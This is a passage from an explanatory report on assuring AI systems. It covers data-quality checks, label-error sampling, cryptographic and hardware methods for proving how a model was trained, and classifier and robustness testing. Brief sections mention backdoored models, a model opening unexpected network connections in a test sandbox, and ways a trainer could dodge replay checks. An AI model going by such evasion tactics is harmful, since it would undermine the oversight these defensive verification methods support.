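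In *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) report that companies hardly use the ISO measures because the standards don't specify how to compute them. The measure of syntactic accuracy, for instance, counts syntactically accurate values but gives no method for recognising them. Jung and colleagues found that software can compute some measures from the data alone, such as the share of items with a label. Others need a clean reference dataset or a limit set by an expert. A few, such as representativeness, need human judgement every time.

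They then programmed 20 of the measures and tested them on a 1,000-row table of hospital data, corrupting up to half of the values. Their version of syntactic accuracy checks whether a value has appeared in clean data. It fell by 0.49 when they introduced typing errors, but by only 0.004 when they replaced values with other valid ones from the same column. A measure that used a language model to judge each value in context fell by 0.57 after the same replacements. Another measure rose as the data got worse, because its score increases with the number of values that occur only once, and typing errors create such values.

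For the bank, the most dangerous errors are probably values that are valid but wrong. If a clerk marks a defaulted loan as "repaid", the entry passes every format check, and the model learns from a false outcome. An auditor who receives high scores should therefore ask which errors would have lowered them.

### A worked example: pedestrians at night

Suppose the carmaker allows the detector to miss at most 7% of pedestrians at night. The data team has to turn this limit into requirements that someone can check.

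The team first checks the share of night-time examples. In the company's recordings, 20% of the pedestrians its cars pass appear at night. In trial runs, however, the night-time miss rate keeps falling until night-time pedestrians make up 30% of the training examples. The team sets 30% as the minimum, so a dataset with 200,000 labelled pedestrians needs at least 60,000 seen at night.

The limit on label errors depends on how the team will test the detector, because a test counts only labelled pedestrians. Suppose 2% of pedestrians have no label and the detector misses all of them, which is plausible because a figure too dark for a labeller to see is probably hard for the network to detect too. If the measured miss rate is 5%, the true rate is then 0.98 × 5% + 2% = 6.9%. The team therefore lowers the target miss rate for the test to 5% and allows at most 2% of night-time pedestrians to have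 a missing or misplaced box.

To check this limit, the team needs a sample. It expects an error rate of about 1% and wants to measure it to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 1,520

The inspectors can't simply draw 1,500 boxes and look at them, because a pedestrian without a box would never turn up in such a sample. They choose random night images instead and mark every pedestrian again without seeing the original labels. Suppose they find 1,500 pedestrians, of whom 18 had a missing or misplaced box. The observed error rate p is 1.2%. The Wilson interval, which suits small percentages, gives the range of plausible true rates:

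(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.012, n = 1,500 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 0.76% to 1.89%. The upper end is below 2%, so the labels pass. They would also pass with 19 errors, but with 20 the upper end would be 2.05%. If the inspectors had checked only 300 pedestrians and found four errors, the interval would run from 0.5% to 3.4%, and the team couldn't tell whether the labels met the limit.

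The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the inspectors take ten pedestrians from each of 150 videos, one tired labeller may have made errors throughout a video. With a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same video, the sample is equivalent to 1,500 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 790 independent pedestrians. The upper end rises to 2.2% and the labels fail. Taking a few pedestrians from each of many videos is better. The inspectors may also miss the same dark figures the labellers missed, so they should compare the images with laser scanner data where the car had a scanner.

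*Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) proposed that other suppliers recheck 20% of the labelled data. Here that would mean 12,000 night-time pedestrians, eight times the sample of 1,500. A sample's precision depends mainly on the number checked, so 1,500 would be enough even for a dataset ten times as large.

### What Article 10 asks

The bank's credit model falls directly under Article 10 of the AI Act. As Jung and colleagues summarise, training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete. The provider must also examine the data for possible biases and identify gaps that could prevent compliance.

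The Act gives no percentages for how representative or error-free the data must be. If 15% of the bank's applicants are self-employed but only 6% of its loan records come from self-employed people, the bank has to decide whether the data are "sufficiently" representative and be ready to defend its answer. "To the best extent possible" leaves open how much checking a provider must do, and supervisors might disagree about whether a carmaker's 2% limit on label errors is strict enough. The European standards on dataset quality and bias may narrow this discretion, but they are still drafts. For now, CEN/CLC/JTC 21's technical report *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* offers guidance that draws on ISO/IEC 5259-2.

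The bank also has to decide whom the data should represent. ISO/IEC defines the target population as the one "to which inferences are to be made", which for the credit model means everyone who applies. But the bank knows only how the people it accepted repaid their loans, so its records can be complete and free of errors and still not represent the applicants it refused. Some lenders buy data on how those people repaid other lenders, or approve a small random sample of applicants they would normally refuse. Both methods help, but the lender loses money whenever someone in the random sample defaults.

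### Where no accepted check exists

No accepted test shows that a dataset covers the conditions in which people will use the system, because a team can count only the conditions it has thought of. Hawkins lists six for road signs: rain, fog, glare, surrounding light, damage to the sign, and objects in front of it. Each has three or four levels, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The 52,000 images average about 1,200 per class, too few to include every combination, although some combinations never occur in reality.

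A team could settle for covering every pair of levels, as software testers often do, which leaves 183 pairs. But snow on the sign isn't on the list, so neither count would show that it was missing. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend detectors that recognise unfamiliar inputs after release. These can reveal a gap in the data, but only once the car is on the road.

Labels raise a different problem when experts disagree. One requirement in the same paper allows pedestrians who are up to 70% hidden. Two careful people might well estimate that a pedestrian behind a van is 60% and 80% hidden, and further checking can't settle the matter because the image doesn't show the hidden part. Teams can ask several people to label such cases and let a senior colleague decide. Keeping all the answers and reporting the detector's results on disputed cases separately is more informative.

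Abbaspour and colleagues report that using software to propose labels can cut manual work by 33 to 36% with almost the same accuracy. But if two labellers start from the same proposal, their agreement is weaker evidence that the label is right.

Synthetic images can fill gaps that a team has found. Hawkins's team has too few images with heavy rain, so it creates more with generative AI and checks a random sample of them for realism. Abbaspour and colleagues add synthetic shadow scenes to the test set as evidence of safety. This evidence is weak if the same generator also supplied training images, because the model may have learned the generator's style of shadow. Keeping real images for the final test is safer. If the team has both real and synthetic images of the same condition, it can also compare the model's results on both.

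The text collections used to train large language models are too large for people to read in full. If a collection has a billion documents, one person spending ten seconds on each would need about 1,700 years of full-time work. A random sample of 1,500 documents can show roughly how much of the collection is spam. But if one document in a million contains somebody's medical records, the collection has about 1,000 such documents, and the sample has only a 0.15% chance of including any of them.

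Developers rely on automatic filters and documentation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the three frameworks behind most data-quality programmes were not written for training data, and that datasheets fill part of the gap. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Readers have to trust that whoever wrote it was honest, and even an accurate datasheet doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on that dataset.

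## Proving how a model was trained

An auditor can compare the bank's data records with its training log, but the bank produces both. The steward types a version number into the records, and software that the bank's engineers control writes the log. The two could still match if somebody trained the model on different loans.

The surest check is to repeat the training with the same data, program and random seed, and compare the results. This is feasible for the credit model, which may need only minutes on one computer, if the bank lets an outsider use its data. Training a large language model can take thousands of processors weeks, and few auditors could afford to repeat that to check a log. Even with the same inputs, the results may differ slightly, because processors working in parallel can add numbers in a different order, which changes how the sums are rounded.

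### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same hash, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the bank's steward records the hash of the March dataset and sends it to the auditor before training, the bank can't later present another file as that dataset.

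A Merkle tree covers many records with a single hash. Software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. For the bank's 412,000 loans, this takes 19 rounds. To prove later that a particular loan was in the dataset, the bank needs to show only that loan and 19 hashes.

A digital signature uses two keys. An organization signs a hash with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attestation is a signed, machine-checkable statement about how a file was produced. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the statement is true.

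*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) applies these tools to individual training examples. The paper's system, FG-Trac, logs when each example enters the dataset, whether it goes into the training or test set, and when the training program uses it. It then publishes the Merkle root of the log on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single participant can rewrite. With this log, a patient could find out whether a hospital had trained a model on their brain scan.

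In a test with 60,000 small images, FG-Trac could retrieve the history of every image, and each pass through the training data took less than 2% longer. On two datasets of brain scans, a pass took 2.5 and 2.9 times as long. FG-Trac protects the log only once the root is public, and Chen and colleagues assume that the operator lets the logging run as designed. If an engineer switches off the logging and adds more images, the log does not show it.

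### Tools from the software supply chain

Software companies already use attestations because most programs contain parts that other people wrote. An attestation in the open in-toto format has three main parts: the name and hash of the file it describes, the type of claim, and the claim itself. A supplier could use one to state that a certain script and dataset produced the pedestrian detector's weights.

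SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard it is to forge such a record. Its levels for building software are:

- Level 0 has no requirements.
- Level 1 requires a record of how the file was built, which may be incomplete or unsigned.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record.
- Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key away from the build steps that its users write.

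If the supplier trained the detector on a service that met level 3, the supplier's engineers could not easily forge the service's record. But the levels grade the build process and don't measure the quality of the data or the model.

In model signing, a tool hashes each of a trained model's files, including its weights, and signs the list of hashes. Many such tools use Sigstore, an open-source service that ties a signature to an identity, such as an email account, and records it in a public log. The carmaker can then check that the weights in the car are the ones its supplier released.

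A bill of materials for AI lists the models, datasets and software packages in a product, often with their versions, hashes and licences. Two common formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. ISO and IEC adopted a version of SPDX as a standard in 2021, but that version lacked the sections for AI and datasets, which SPDX added in version 3.0. If a dataset turns out to be faulty, a company with accurate bills of materials can quickly find every model that used it.

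### Checking claims at a gate

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose combining these tools in a gate that checks a model before a company trains it further or puts it to use. They list six claims about training and six about release:

| Training claims | Release claims |
|---|---|
| Datasets, with versions or hashes, and how the training program sampled from them | The model's name, version and hash |
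| Training scripts and configuration | A file format that cannot run hidden code when the model loads |
| Software packages and their versions | Whether the model comes with custom code |
| Settings such as the learning rate, and random seeds | Results of scans for malware |
| Type of processor and driver versions | Results of basic tests |
| Start and end times, and hashes of the logs and output files | Permissions the model needs, such as network access |

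The training claims become in-toto attestations, signed through Sigstore and bound to the model's hash. If anyone changes the weights, the hash no longer matches, so the claims don't apply to the new file. The release claims go into a CycloneDX bill of materials, with evidence such as scan reports.

Suppose the bank downloads a language model for its customer-service chatbot. The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and scans the files. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the model and records the reasons. In Tan and colleagues' example, a downloaded model has no signer and its format can run code during loading, so the gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. If the company also loads the model in an isolated test environment and the model tries to open unexpected network connections, the gate can block it.

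Tan and colleagues have not yet reported results. They plan to test the gate with a compromised software package, malicious models from the Hugging Face website, and models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a rare input sets off. They will measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. High coverage would not prove that the gate stops the attacks, because an attack can trigger a rule without leading to the right decision. They also plan to measure delays and false alarms, and they acknowledge that scanning alone can't reliably find a backdoor.

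An honest company can use this gate to reject files from strangers. An auditor who doubts the company needs more evidence, because the company may have signed false claims about its own training.

### Replaying a random sample of updates

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, assume that the trainer may cheat. Training consists of many updates, in each of which the program takes a batch of examples and slightly adjusts the weights. Their system runs beside the training program and handles each update in four steps:

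1. It records a hash of the batch and fingerprints of the weights and of the optimiser state, which is the information the learning algorithm carries from one update to the next.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimiser state.
3. It derives a random-looking number from these records and decides from that number whether to check the update. In the experiments it checked 1% of updates, by repeating the calculation and comparing the results.
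4. It signs the record together with a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old record breaks the chain.

The order matters because the trainer has to commit to the result of an update before finding out whether the system will check it.

Hashing billions of weights at every update would be slow, so the system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the smaller result. A trainer could look for changes that leave this result the same, but Liu and Sharma prove that such changes can't be confined to a few weights, which makes them easier to detect. They also tried to make such changes to a 100-million-parameter model, but every change that meaningfully affected its output also changed the hash.

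The record also contains hashes of short passages of the training text. A verifier who has a set of test questions can use these hashes to check whether the model trained on them. A similar record for the pedestrian detector could reveal test images in the training set, but not the frames that came right after them in the same video, because even a slightly different image has a different hash.

For a language model with 2.02 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. At that rate, a 30-day run would take up to about 36 days.

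A simplified calculation shows how well the replay works. Suppose the system replays each update with probability p and always recognises a false one. If k updates are false, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The chance is the same whether the 300 false updates are in a run of 10,000 updates or a million. With ten false updates it falls to about 10%, and with one it is 1%.

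The low figure for a single update is a weakness, because one update can contain many examples. If each batch has 1,000 documents, a trainer could put 300 undeclared documents into one update, which would have a 99% chance of not being replayed. Liu and Sharma detected almost every attack large enough to matter in their experiments on corrupted data, but they had spread the false data evenly over the run. A model may partly forget what it learned from a single batch, so concentrating the data could also weaken the attack. Replaying more updates would make detection more likely but would take more compute.

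A cheating trainer could also keep restarting until a run escapes detection. With 300 false updates, this would take about 20 attempts on average. The protocol therefore has the verifier register each attempt and treat an abandoned run as a failure.

The most doubtful part of the method is the attestation software, which makes the records and checks the replays on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise this program so that its keys are hard to find. They assume that the trainer can't imitate it, extract its code or modify it without breaking the record. Programs of this type have a poor history. In 2004, cryptographers broke the first published design for hiding a cipher key this way. The formal proof assumes a stronger, cryptographic link to the software, but the reported speeds are for the disguised program. The method makes cheating much harder, but a trainer with enough skill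 and motive might still manage it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. For example, a developer could prove that a certain training program, applied to a certain dataset, produced a certain set of weights. The developer first commits to the dataset with a short fingerprint that fixes the data without disclosing them, then expresses the training as equations over whole numbers and proves that they all hold.

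*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why the verifier doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation. Much of training consists of multiplying matrices, and each entry of the result is a large sum. In the sumcheck protocol, the verifier sends a random number in each round, and the developer's answer halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. A developer who has cheated will almost certainly fail the check. For functions that are awkward to write as sums, the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table.

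These proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. *zkDL* (2023) described its method as the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. According to Liu and Sharma, proving each update takes just under a second for a model of 10 million parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached 13 billion parameters by proving only fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model to a new task. It covers a form of fine-tuning that requires less computation because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition, so the proof doesn't show how the original model was trained.

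Liao and colleagues took between 122 and 249 seconds, depending on the model, to prove a single update with one training example. The commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, and checking the proof took less than four seconds. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at about 1,000 times the time the update itself takes. For the slowest model, proving a short run of 1,000 such updates would take almost three days, or about nine if every update needed new commitments.

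*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports a faster system that takes 17 to 31 seconds per update. The system also ties the proof to a list of data sources and licences, and enforces quotas on how much data comes from each source. But Xia and colleagues list its model size as not reported, so the speeds are hard to compare.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that a proof of training hides the data and the weights but not the training procedure, because the verifier needs the procedure to check the proof. Developers often treat the procedure as a trade secret. In Liu and Sharma's system, the verifier needs only a hash of it.

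*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove how a finished model performs instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves what score the model gets on them. Because the weights are fixed first, the developer can't adapt the model to the test. Proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion, however long the training had lasted. This is far more practical than proving the training, but the auditor learns only how the model performs on those texts, not what data the developer used.

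### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's other software can't read or change. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs a report containing the hash, using a key certified by the manufacturer. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can then check which program ran.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models, using an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor. The system hashes the dataset, settings and resulting model, and the signed report links them. Training programs usually read examples in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash, so the system turns each example and its position in the dataset into a number and multiplies the numbers together. The result is the same in any order.

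The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters and fine-tuned others with up to 8 billion. The added time was below 11% for common operations but much higher for some checks on data. Computing one statistic over a large dataset on disk took 577 minutes instead of 332, or 74% longer. When they loaded the same dataset into protected memory first, the added time was negligible. These figures exclude the time added by the protected mode itself, because the comparison runs used it too.

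The signed report describes the software as it was at the start. If an attacker later exploits a fault in a machine-learning library and replaces the weights, the report won't show it. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, addresses this problem. Its system, EVOLVE, checks where a program writes to memory and which functions it calls while it runs. EVOLVE sets four flags, which show whether the requested operation started and finished and whether any forbidden write or call occurred. A verifier accepts the result only if all four flags have the required values.

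With EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks, and the added time was always less than two milliseconds. But these tests covered predictions on an ordinary processor, not training, and EVOLVE can't observe what a graphics processor writes to memory. For now, it would be more useful for a credit model built from decision trees, where the bank could prove that the approved model produced a particular applicant's score.

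Neither system is designed to stop physical attacks or side-channel attacks, such as working out a secret key from a program's timing. This matters when the trainer owns the machines and can open them. Renting the machines from an independent cloud company would reduce the risk, but the verifier would then have to trust that company too.

The table compares the four approaches by the largest models in their tests.

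| Method | Largest scale tested | Added cost | What a verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replay (Training Witnesses) | Training, 2.02 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time | That the trainer can't alter or imitate the attestation software |
| Zero-knowledge proof (zkLoRA) | Fine-tuning, 13 billion parameters, one example per update | About 1,000 times the update | The cryptography and its implementation |
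| Secure hardware (PAL\*M) | Training, 124 million parameters; fine-tuning, 8 billion | Under 11% for common operations | Intel and NVIDIA |
| Secure hardware (EVOLVE) | Predictions, models of up to 29 MB | On average 7% for trees and 113% for small networks | Intel's hardware and firmware |

Secure hardware is probably the most practical choice for a company that wants to prove a fine-tuning run today. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense when the model is small enough and the two sides can't agree on a hardware manufacturer to trust. None of these experiments comes close to the size of a full training run for a leading language model.

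### What a true record leaves open

A valid proof shows that a given program turned a given input into a given output, but not that the input was accurate or complete. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about web data in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*: a system can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it rained. Similarly, the bank could prove which file of loans it used even if some outcomes in the file were wrong, and the carmaker could prove every update of a detector that had seen too few images taken at dusk. Either model could do harm even though its training record is true.

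The record is still useful because it connects the data checks to the finished model. Without it, the carmaker's inspectors could spend weeks checking 1,500 night-time pedestrians in a dataset that nobody used to train the car's detector. After an accident, the record would also help investigators establish which images the network had learned from.

ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/PAS 8800 require documents and records, and the AI Act requires technical documentation, but none of them requires a cryptographic proof of training. No other AI standard in force appears to require one. An auditor may accept signed attestations as evidence, but can't fail the bank under ISO/IEC 42001 just for keeping ordinary logs.

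## Testing the trained model

A training record can show which images the pedestrian detector learned from, but to find out how often it misses people, engineers have to run it on images that weren't used to train it. Several standards describe how to run this test, but none of those in the table sets a minimum score.

| Document | Subject | Edition and status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Measuring classification | Published 2022; a draft replacement was registered in May 2026 |
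| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Robustness of neural networks, overview | Published 2021 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Robustness, formal methods | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Robustness, statistical methods | Draft; voting on the enquiry has closed |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI | Published November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3 | Verification and validation analysis | Second final draft, February 2026 |
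| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | In preparation since April 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Systems that generate text | Working draft |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model for AI systems | Published 2023; second edition in draft |
| ISO/PAS 8800, clause 12 | Verification and validation in road vehicles | Published December 2024 |

The broadest of these is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), part 2 of the 42119 series. It adapts an older family of software-testing standards to AI, and teams using it choose their tests according to risk. A carmaker whose worst risk is missing a pedestrian would put most of its testing effort into pedestrian detection.

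ISO/IEC 25059 lists qualities of an AI system. The team can check its own requirements against the list to see whether they are complete, which helps it decide what to test. According to arc42, a reference site for software architects, the qualities include robustness and intervenability. Intervenability is how well an operator can step in before the system does harm. If the bank has written requirements for the credit model's accuracy but none for letting staff stop it, the comparison should reveal the gap.

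Clause 12 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers tests of the AI component by itself, then tests of the integrated AI system, and finally safety validation. The document also compares virtual and physical testing. Each project tests against its own safety requirements and thresholds, which it derives under an earlier clause.

### Measuring a classifier

A classifier sorts its inputs into classes, such as "will repay" and "will default". Its accuracy is the share it sorts correctly, which can be a misleading measure of how well it works. Suppose 50 of 1,000 loan applicants would default. A model that approves everyone is right about the other 950, so its accuracy is 95% even though it catches no defaulters. A second model flags 60 applicants, of whom 30 would default. It catches 60% of the defaulters, but its accuracy is also 95% because it makes 30 false alarms and misses 20 defaulters.

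*Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (ISO/IEC TS 4213, 2022) warns about such unbalanced data and lists other measures, including the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For the credit model, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

TS 4213 also covers test conditions, including information leakage and channel effects. Information leakage occurs when the model has information during testing that it won't have in use. If the loan records include the date on which a debt collector first called, the model can predict defaults almost perfectly, but no new applicant has such a date. Channel effects are traces that the collection method leaves in the data. If all the night images with pedestrians came from one camera, the detector might learn to recognise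 the camera rather than the pedestrians.

A higher score can also be luck. As an example of a typical claim, ISO/IEC cites a new model with 97.8% accuracy where the best earlier one had 96.2%. Whether this means anything depends partly on the size of the test. TS 4213 includes the McNemar test, which compares two models on the same examples and uses only those on which exactly one of them is right:

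(b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b counts the examples that only the new model got right, and c those that only the old one did. If the models were equally good, a result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. With 500 images, b might be 14 and c 6, which gives 3.2, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 images and twice the counts, the result is 6.4, which is above 3.84.

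But if the team tried 20 new models and reported the best, one of them might well have passed by luck. The Bonferroni correction, also in TS 4213, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the result must exceed about 9.1, so 6.4 is no longer enough. An auditor who sees one impressive comparison should therefore ask how many others the team made.

ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, the planned replacement for TS 4213, extends these methods to models that estimate quantities, group similar items or recommend things.

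### How many tests a low failure rate takes

Percentages like these are too coarse for a safety function. Suppose the carmaker wants to show that the detector fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

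(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 tests without a failure.

One failure in those 30,000 tests raises the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. To bring it back to 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 47,000 tests in total with only that one failure, or 63,000 with two. If the team retrains the detector on the case it failed, it needs a new set of tests, because the original tests would have influenced the new version.

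A good detector may fail this examination too. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of passing all 30,000 tests. A team that expects its detector to be only slightly better than the target should plan for many more tests and decide in advance how many failures it will accept.

Each test must also be a separate encounter. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 30,000 images in under 17 minutes, and these may show only a few dozen people.

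Even with independent tests, the bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose 1% of the 30,000 encounters took place at dusk, but customers meet 10% of their pedestrians at dusk. The detector passed all 300 dusk tests, so the bound for dusk is 3/300, or 1%, and even a million more tests at noon would not lower it. If the detector does miss 1% of pedestrians at dusk, customers' cars will miss at least 1 in 1,000 overall, ten times the rate the carmaker thought it had ruled out.

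### Deriving the target from system safety

The permitted failure rate should follow from what the whole system can tolerate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives such a rate for an aircraft system that uses a camera and a neural network to look for no-entry signs during taxiing and warns the pilots if they approach one. The pilots are also watching for signs, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure in aviation practice and may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours.

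1. Engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of components combine into a failure of the system. It allows the sign detector to fail in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.
2. The network examines 12 images in the time available for a warning. The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so the warning fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more.
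3. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability m, and the misses are independent, the chance of a failed warning is

   Σ C(12, i) mⁱ (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

   where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This reaches 2 in 10,000 when m is about 12.4%.
4. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. The formula then gives a failure rate of about 0.5 in 10,000.
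5. The last step is the size of the test. To measure the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being further off, the team needs 26,393 independent images.

A network that misses a tenth of the images could be safe enough because the warning needs only half of them. The allowed miss rate depends on the probability distribution used. Pai reports that an earlier analysis of the same aircraft system used a different distribution and allowed a miss rate of 19%, with five detections needed for a warning. Under Pai's formula, a system with those values fails in about 4 of 10,000 operations, twice the target.

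Pai acknowledges that the independence assumption in step 3 is false because successive images are related, as they are in SMIRK's sequences. Pai argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting requirements but not for verifying them, and that engineers must test the finished detector on realistic sequences.

Suppose low sun affects 1% of taxi operations, and the network misses the sign in 60% of the images from those operations. It misses the sign in 9.5% of the images from the other operations, so the average is 10% and the network meets the requirement for single images. But in low sun the warning fails about 67% of the time, which alone causes about 67 failures in 10,000 operations, more than 30 times the target.

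The single-image requirement therefore helps the people who train the network, but passing it is weak evidence that the warning works, so the team also has to test complete approaches to a sign. By the 3/n rule, the team would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failed warning to support the target of 2 in 10,000. The same applies to the pedestrian detector if the car combines several images before it brakes.

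Pai's derivation also leaves out false alarms and assumes that the camera works properly. Its main advantage over a figure such as "93% accuracy" is that a reviewer can trace its result back to an accident the engineers want to prevent, and challenge any step on the way.

### Testing robustness

Robustness tests should expose problems caused by conditions such as low sun. Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance under unusual conditions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the draft of part 3 of the 24029 series, distinguishes unusual inputs within the intended domain from inputs outside it. For a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany, background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside it.

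A change in the mix of speakers can also affect accuracy. If the recogniser correctly recognises 95% of men's words and 85% of women's, its accuracy is 90% when half the speakers are women. In a call centre where 80% of callers are women, it falls to 87%, even though no single voice is unusual.

The draft requires the team to specify which disturbances the network should withstand, such as rain or a dirty lens. The team tests each one separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. The test data must represent the conditions of use. For each test, the team sets a threshold beforehand and writes down the reasons for choosing it.

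One method compares the network's performance with and without a disturbance such as fog. The draft counts the network as robust if the drop is smaller than a set limit, which can favour a bad model. If the limit is five percentage points, a detector that finds 97% of pedestrians in clear weather and 90% in fog fails, while one that finds 60% in clear weather and 58% in fog passes. The carmaker therefore also needs a minimum for performance in fog.

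Another method compares a network's outputs on pairs of inputs that differ only in the disturbance. For example, engineers could add artificial fog to 2,000 street images and count how many pedestrians the network detects in the original images but not in the foggy ones. Because this test compares two outputs of the same network, it can work without labels, but it does not reveal pedestrians the network misses in both images.

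Some measures describe the geometry of the network's outputs or estimate the smallest change that would alter its decision. ISO/IEC recommends using these to compare networks, not to prove that any one is robust. It is less cautious about confidence in the draft, where it treats consistently confident predictions as a sign of robustness. Confidence alone is poor evidence, because in Yang and Wang's simulations a detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else.

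If a team sets no threshold at the outset, the rules say it must choose one during development, taking the performance of a baseline into account. This is practical when nobody knows what is achievable, but it lets the team choose a threshold its model can already meet. The auditor should compare the date the team set the threshold with the dates of the first test results.

Installing the network can change its behaviour too. Engineers often store the weights with less precision to fit them into the car's computer, so a weight of 0.0317 might become 0.03. The draft recommends checking statistically that the installed network still meets its thresholds, since results from the data centre are not enough to show this.

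### Proving a property of a network

Tests on foggy images cover only a sample of the possible inputs, but formal verification can cover every input within a defined range. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), part 2 of the 24029 series, describes how to choose and use such methods. Engineers state a property mathematically, and a program searches for an input that violates it. The program proves that no such input exists, finds one, or reaches no conclusion.

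Here is a network small enough to check by hand. Its only input, x, is the contrast of a shape against its background. It has two neurons:

```
A = max(0, x)
B = max(0, x − 0.5)
output = A − B − 0.2
```

The network reports a pedestrian if the output is above zero. In one image the contrast is 0.5, so A is 0.5, B is 0 and the output is 0.3. The engineers want to prove that the network still reports a pedestrian if the contrast changes by up to 0.2 in either direction, which means the output must be positive for every contrast x from 0.3 to 0.7.

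Interval bounds provide a quick first check. Over this range, A lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and B between 0 and 0.2. The lower bound on the output is therefore 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the check is inconclusive. But this bound combines A at a contrast of 0.3 with B at a contrast of 0.7, and a single image can't have both contrasts.

The program therefore splits the range at 0.5, where B switches on:

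- From 0.3 to 0.5, B is 0 and A is at least 0.3, so the output is at least 0.1.
- From 0.5 to 0.7, A is at least 0.5 and B at most 0.2, so the output is again at least 0.1.

The output is positive in both halves, which proves the property for all infinitely many values in the range. If the engineers allow a change of 0.4, the program finds a counterexample at a contrast of 0.1, where the output is −0.1.

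Splitting takes a lot of computation in larger networks. Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can produce more than a billion. Modern tools use tighter bounds than simple intervals and split only where they have to, but they still run out of time on many problems.

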